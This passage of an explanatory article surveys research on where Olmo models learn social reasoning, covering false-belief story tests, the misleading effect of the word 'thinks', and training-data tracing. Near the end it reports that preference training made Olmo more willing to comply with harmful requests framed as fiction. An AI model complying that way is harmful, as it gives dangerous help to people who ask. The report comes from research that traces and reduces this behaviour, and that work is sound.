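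Other researchers have traced answers by matching words instead of gradients. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) includes a case study of moral reasoning in Olmo 2 32B, a larger model from Ai2's previous generation. The case study used OLMoTrace, which searches the training data for phrases in a model's response. Most of the matches came from pretraining data, particularly DCLM web text. For responses in languages other than English, more of the matches came from later stages of training.

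That result is consistent with the Georgia Tech team's decision to look for social reasoning in pretraining data. But pretraining data is by far the largest part of the model's training data, so most matches would probably come from it anyway. According to the study itself, later training data contains explanations that resemble a model's moral arguments. A match may therefore show where the model learned to express moral reasoning rather than where it acquired the moral knowledge, and the Georgia Tech scores have the same problem.

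### The false-belief task

A different approach is to test a model repeatedly during training to see when an ability appears. Two research groups did this in 2026 with Olmo 2, using the false-belief task, a standard test of theory of mind.

In the original version from the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Children then say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi does not know the chocolate has moved. None of the three- to four-year-olds got it right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

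*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on 192 short stories that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The last sentence stops just before the name of a place, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to *garage* and *fridge*.

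The stories come from 12 templates with 16 versions each. David misses the move in half the versions, so he has a false belief, and watches it in the other half, so his belief is true. The last sentence has two forms, "David thinks the wine is in the" and "David goes to get the wine from the". The remaining variations change which place the story mentions first and last, so a model cannot do well by naming the most recent one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 and concluded that it did not contain these stories.

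The true-belief versions are essential because a model that always chose the garage would get every false-belief question right without tracking what David knew. The published accuracies for Olmo 2 at the end of the main pretraining stage can be converted into the share of stories in which each model chose the original place. A perfect model would choose it in 100% of the stories where David missed the move and 0% of those where he watched.

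| Olmo 2 model | "Goes to get": missed the move | "Goes to get": watched | "Thinks": missed the move | "Thinks": watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

When the last sentence contains *thinks*, the 13B model answers 94% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 83% for people in Trott's study. But it also wrongly chooses the garage in 81% of the stories where David watched Marta move the wine, so what David saw changes its choices by only about 13 percentage points. With "goes to get", the model scores much worse on the false-belief questions, but what David saw makes a difference of 44 points. The wording that produces the higher false-belief score therefore gives weaker evidence that the model is following what David knows.

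With "goes to get", the 7B model nearly always chooses the place where the wine actually is. With "thinks", David's knowledge makes a difference of 25 points. Only the 32B model responds strongly to what he knows under both wordings, and it still makes many mistakes.

The same pattern held across the 17 models, which included Olmo 3. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The word *thinks* also helped with false beliefs and hurt with true ones. Instruction training weakened this effect somewhat, while further training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it.

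Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use the verb *thinks*. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex *knows* it, so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker is unsure or disagrees. A model trained on millions of such sentences may learn that *thinks* usually introduces something false, and so choose the place where the wine isn't.

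The researchers tested this inside the 7B instruct model. They recorded the model's internal activity at the last word of "thinks" and "goes to get" in matched pairs of stories, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it read a "goes to get" story made it more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it while the model read true-belief stories with "thinks" raised accuracy. For each template, the researchers calculated the difference from the other 11, so the effect could not come from details of the story being tested. The experiment shows that the information carried by the wording drives many of the answers, but not which training text the model learned this from.

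### When the ability appeared

Olmo 2 7B learned grammar long before it did better than chance on false-belief stories. Within about 25 billion tokens of pretraining, it passed 80% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Its accuracy on grammar remained stable after that. It took at least 300 billion tokens, about 12 times as long, to stay above chance on the stories, and its accuracy on them rose and fell throughout training. These token counts come from the appendix of the paper by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. The main text puts the two points at 0.05% and 12.5% of the training data, a ratio of 250, but also describes the second as about 25 times longer, so the exact timing is uncertain.

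*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the same 192 stories to compare Olmo 2 with Pythia, a family of EleutherAI models trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size performed at chance, as did the smallest Olmo 2 model, despite its much longer training. Only the 7B and 13B Olmo 2 models improved, mostly towards the end of the first stage of pretraining, so doing better than chance apparently requires both enough weights and enough text.

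Both studies found that the ability appears late and that *thinks* distorts it, but some details differ. Rivière and colleagues describe the 13B model as below chance on false beliefs when the last sentence does not mention David's thoughts, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 54%, slightly above chance. Each condition has only 48 stories, so 54% is 26 correct answers, which is compatible with guessing. The groups also sampled different points in training and calculated word probabilities differently.

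Rivière and colleagues then asked what a model must be able to do before it can follow characters' beliefs. They added simpler questions about the same stories, such as where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it. The 13B model generally learned to answer these earlier than the belief questions and answered them better, as one would expect if reasoning about beliefs builds on knowing the facts.

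Some of its mistakes do not fit that account. The model could identify who had moved the wine to the fridge but not who had put it in the garage. The researchers also changed the last sentence to ask about Marta, who had moved the wine herself and so knew where it was. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model still tended to choose the garage, and it was more likely to do so when David had missed the move. A model that kept a consistent record of who saw what would not make these mistakes about Marta.

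### What the timing adds to the tracing

These studies measure when an ability appears and how easily changes in wording disrupt it, whereas the Georgia Tech study estimates which text supports it. If a learning curve rises at 300 billion tokens, it does not show which of those tokens mattered. Influence scores can help estimate that, but scores calculated at the end of training do not show when the model learned something.

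They are related, however. One of the Georgia Tech team's measures of social text was the rate of words such as *think* and *want*. The results for Olmo 2 suggest that a model can learn a misleading habit from these words as well as something about minds. Training on text full of them might raise a model's score on questions about false beliefs and lower its score on questions about true ones. SocialIQA would not reveal this because it does not test beliefs directly.

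They may also help explain why making Olmo 3 forget text about social life had no clear effect on its answers to ToMBench's simple false-belief questions. If the model partly relies on the usual meaning of *thinks* to answer those questions, it could have learned that meaning from text on almost any topic, so removing one topic would make little difference. In political reports and arguments about sport, for example, writers often use *thinks* to describe beliefs they consider wrong.

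The 192 stories would make good queries for the Georgia Tech method. Researchers could trace Olmo 3's correct answers to two sets of stories that end with *thinks*. In the first set, David missed the move and the answer is the garage; in the second, he watched the move and the answer is the fridge. Documents that teach only the habit should have positive influence on the first set of answers and negative influence on the second. Documents that help the model follow what David knows should have positive influence on both. Researchers could repeat the calculation with versions of the model that Ai2 saved during pretraining, to see whether different text mattered when the ability first appeared.

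### Tracing behaviour after pretraining

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 to follow instructions and then gave it preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair labelled as better. This training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the better one and less likely to produce replies like the other.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used Ai2's public data to find out what preference training had taught Olmo (Ai2, *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior*, 2026). The training had improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to examples in Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset, in which the preferred reply encouraged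 the model to comply with a harmful request and the rejected reply discouraged it from answering. The researchers then tested targeted changes to the data to reduce the problem while keeping the general improvements.

Their method, predictive data debugging, can also forecast which behaviours preference training will strengthen or weaken before the full training run. It found some that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, preference training made Olmo more willing to respond to a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The Georgia Tech method starts from a benchmark, so it can trace only abilities that somebody has already decided to measure.

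Goodfire had an easier problem in several ways. A preference dataset has hundreds of thousands of examples, compared with more than a billion documents in Dolma 3, and each example states which of two replies the model should favour. Ai2 used a method called direct preference optimisation, in which a pair pushes the model's weights roughly in this direction:

push ∝ *g*(preferred reply) − *g*(rejected reply)

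As before, *g* is the change to the weights that would make a piece of text more probable. Anything the two replies share, such as their topic or conversational tone, largely cancels out, leaving the difference that the training rewards. A web page has no rejected version, so style and content stay mixed in its gradient.

Researchers can also check the result more directly at this stage. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 that the team could change one part of the training process and compare the outcome with the official Olmo models. The Georgia Tech team could only approximate this comparison through unlearning.

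The filtering experiments on Olmo 3's fine-tuning data showed that tracing does not always find the cause, even when researchers can retrain the model. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* also reports that many of the behaviours came back even when the researchers trained the model only on coding examples or only on reasoning examples. Their best guess is that these behaviours do not come from a small number of examples.

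Those results and Goodfire's are compatible if some behaviours depend on more specific data than others. Complying with a harmful request presented as fiction is fairly specific, and Goodfire found pairs that directly rewarded it. A model may learn a broad habit, such as validating a user's feelings, from almost any set of polite replies. Social reasoning is probably more like such a habit. If so, tracing would be more useful for explaining why a model misjudges a particular situation than for finding the source of its whole ability.

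Researchers could also use Goodfire's approach to study the stages after pretraining, which the Georgia Tech study left out. They could test each intermediate version of Olmo 3 on SocialIQA to see whether its accuracy changes during preference training. If it does, they could look for the pairs in Dolci that caused the change, remove or reverse them, and repeat that stage of training, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.
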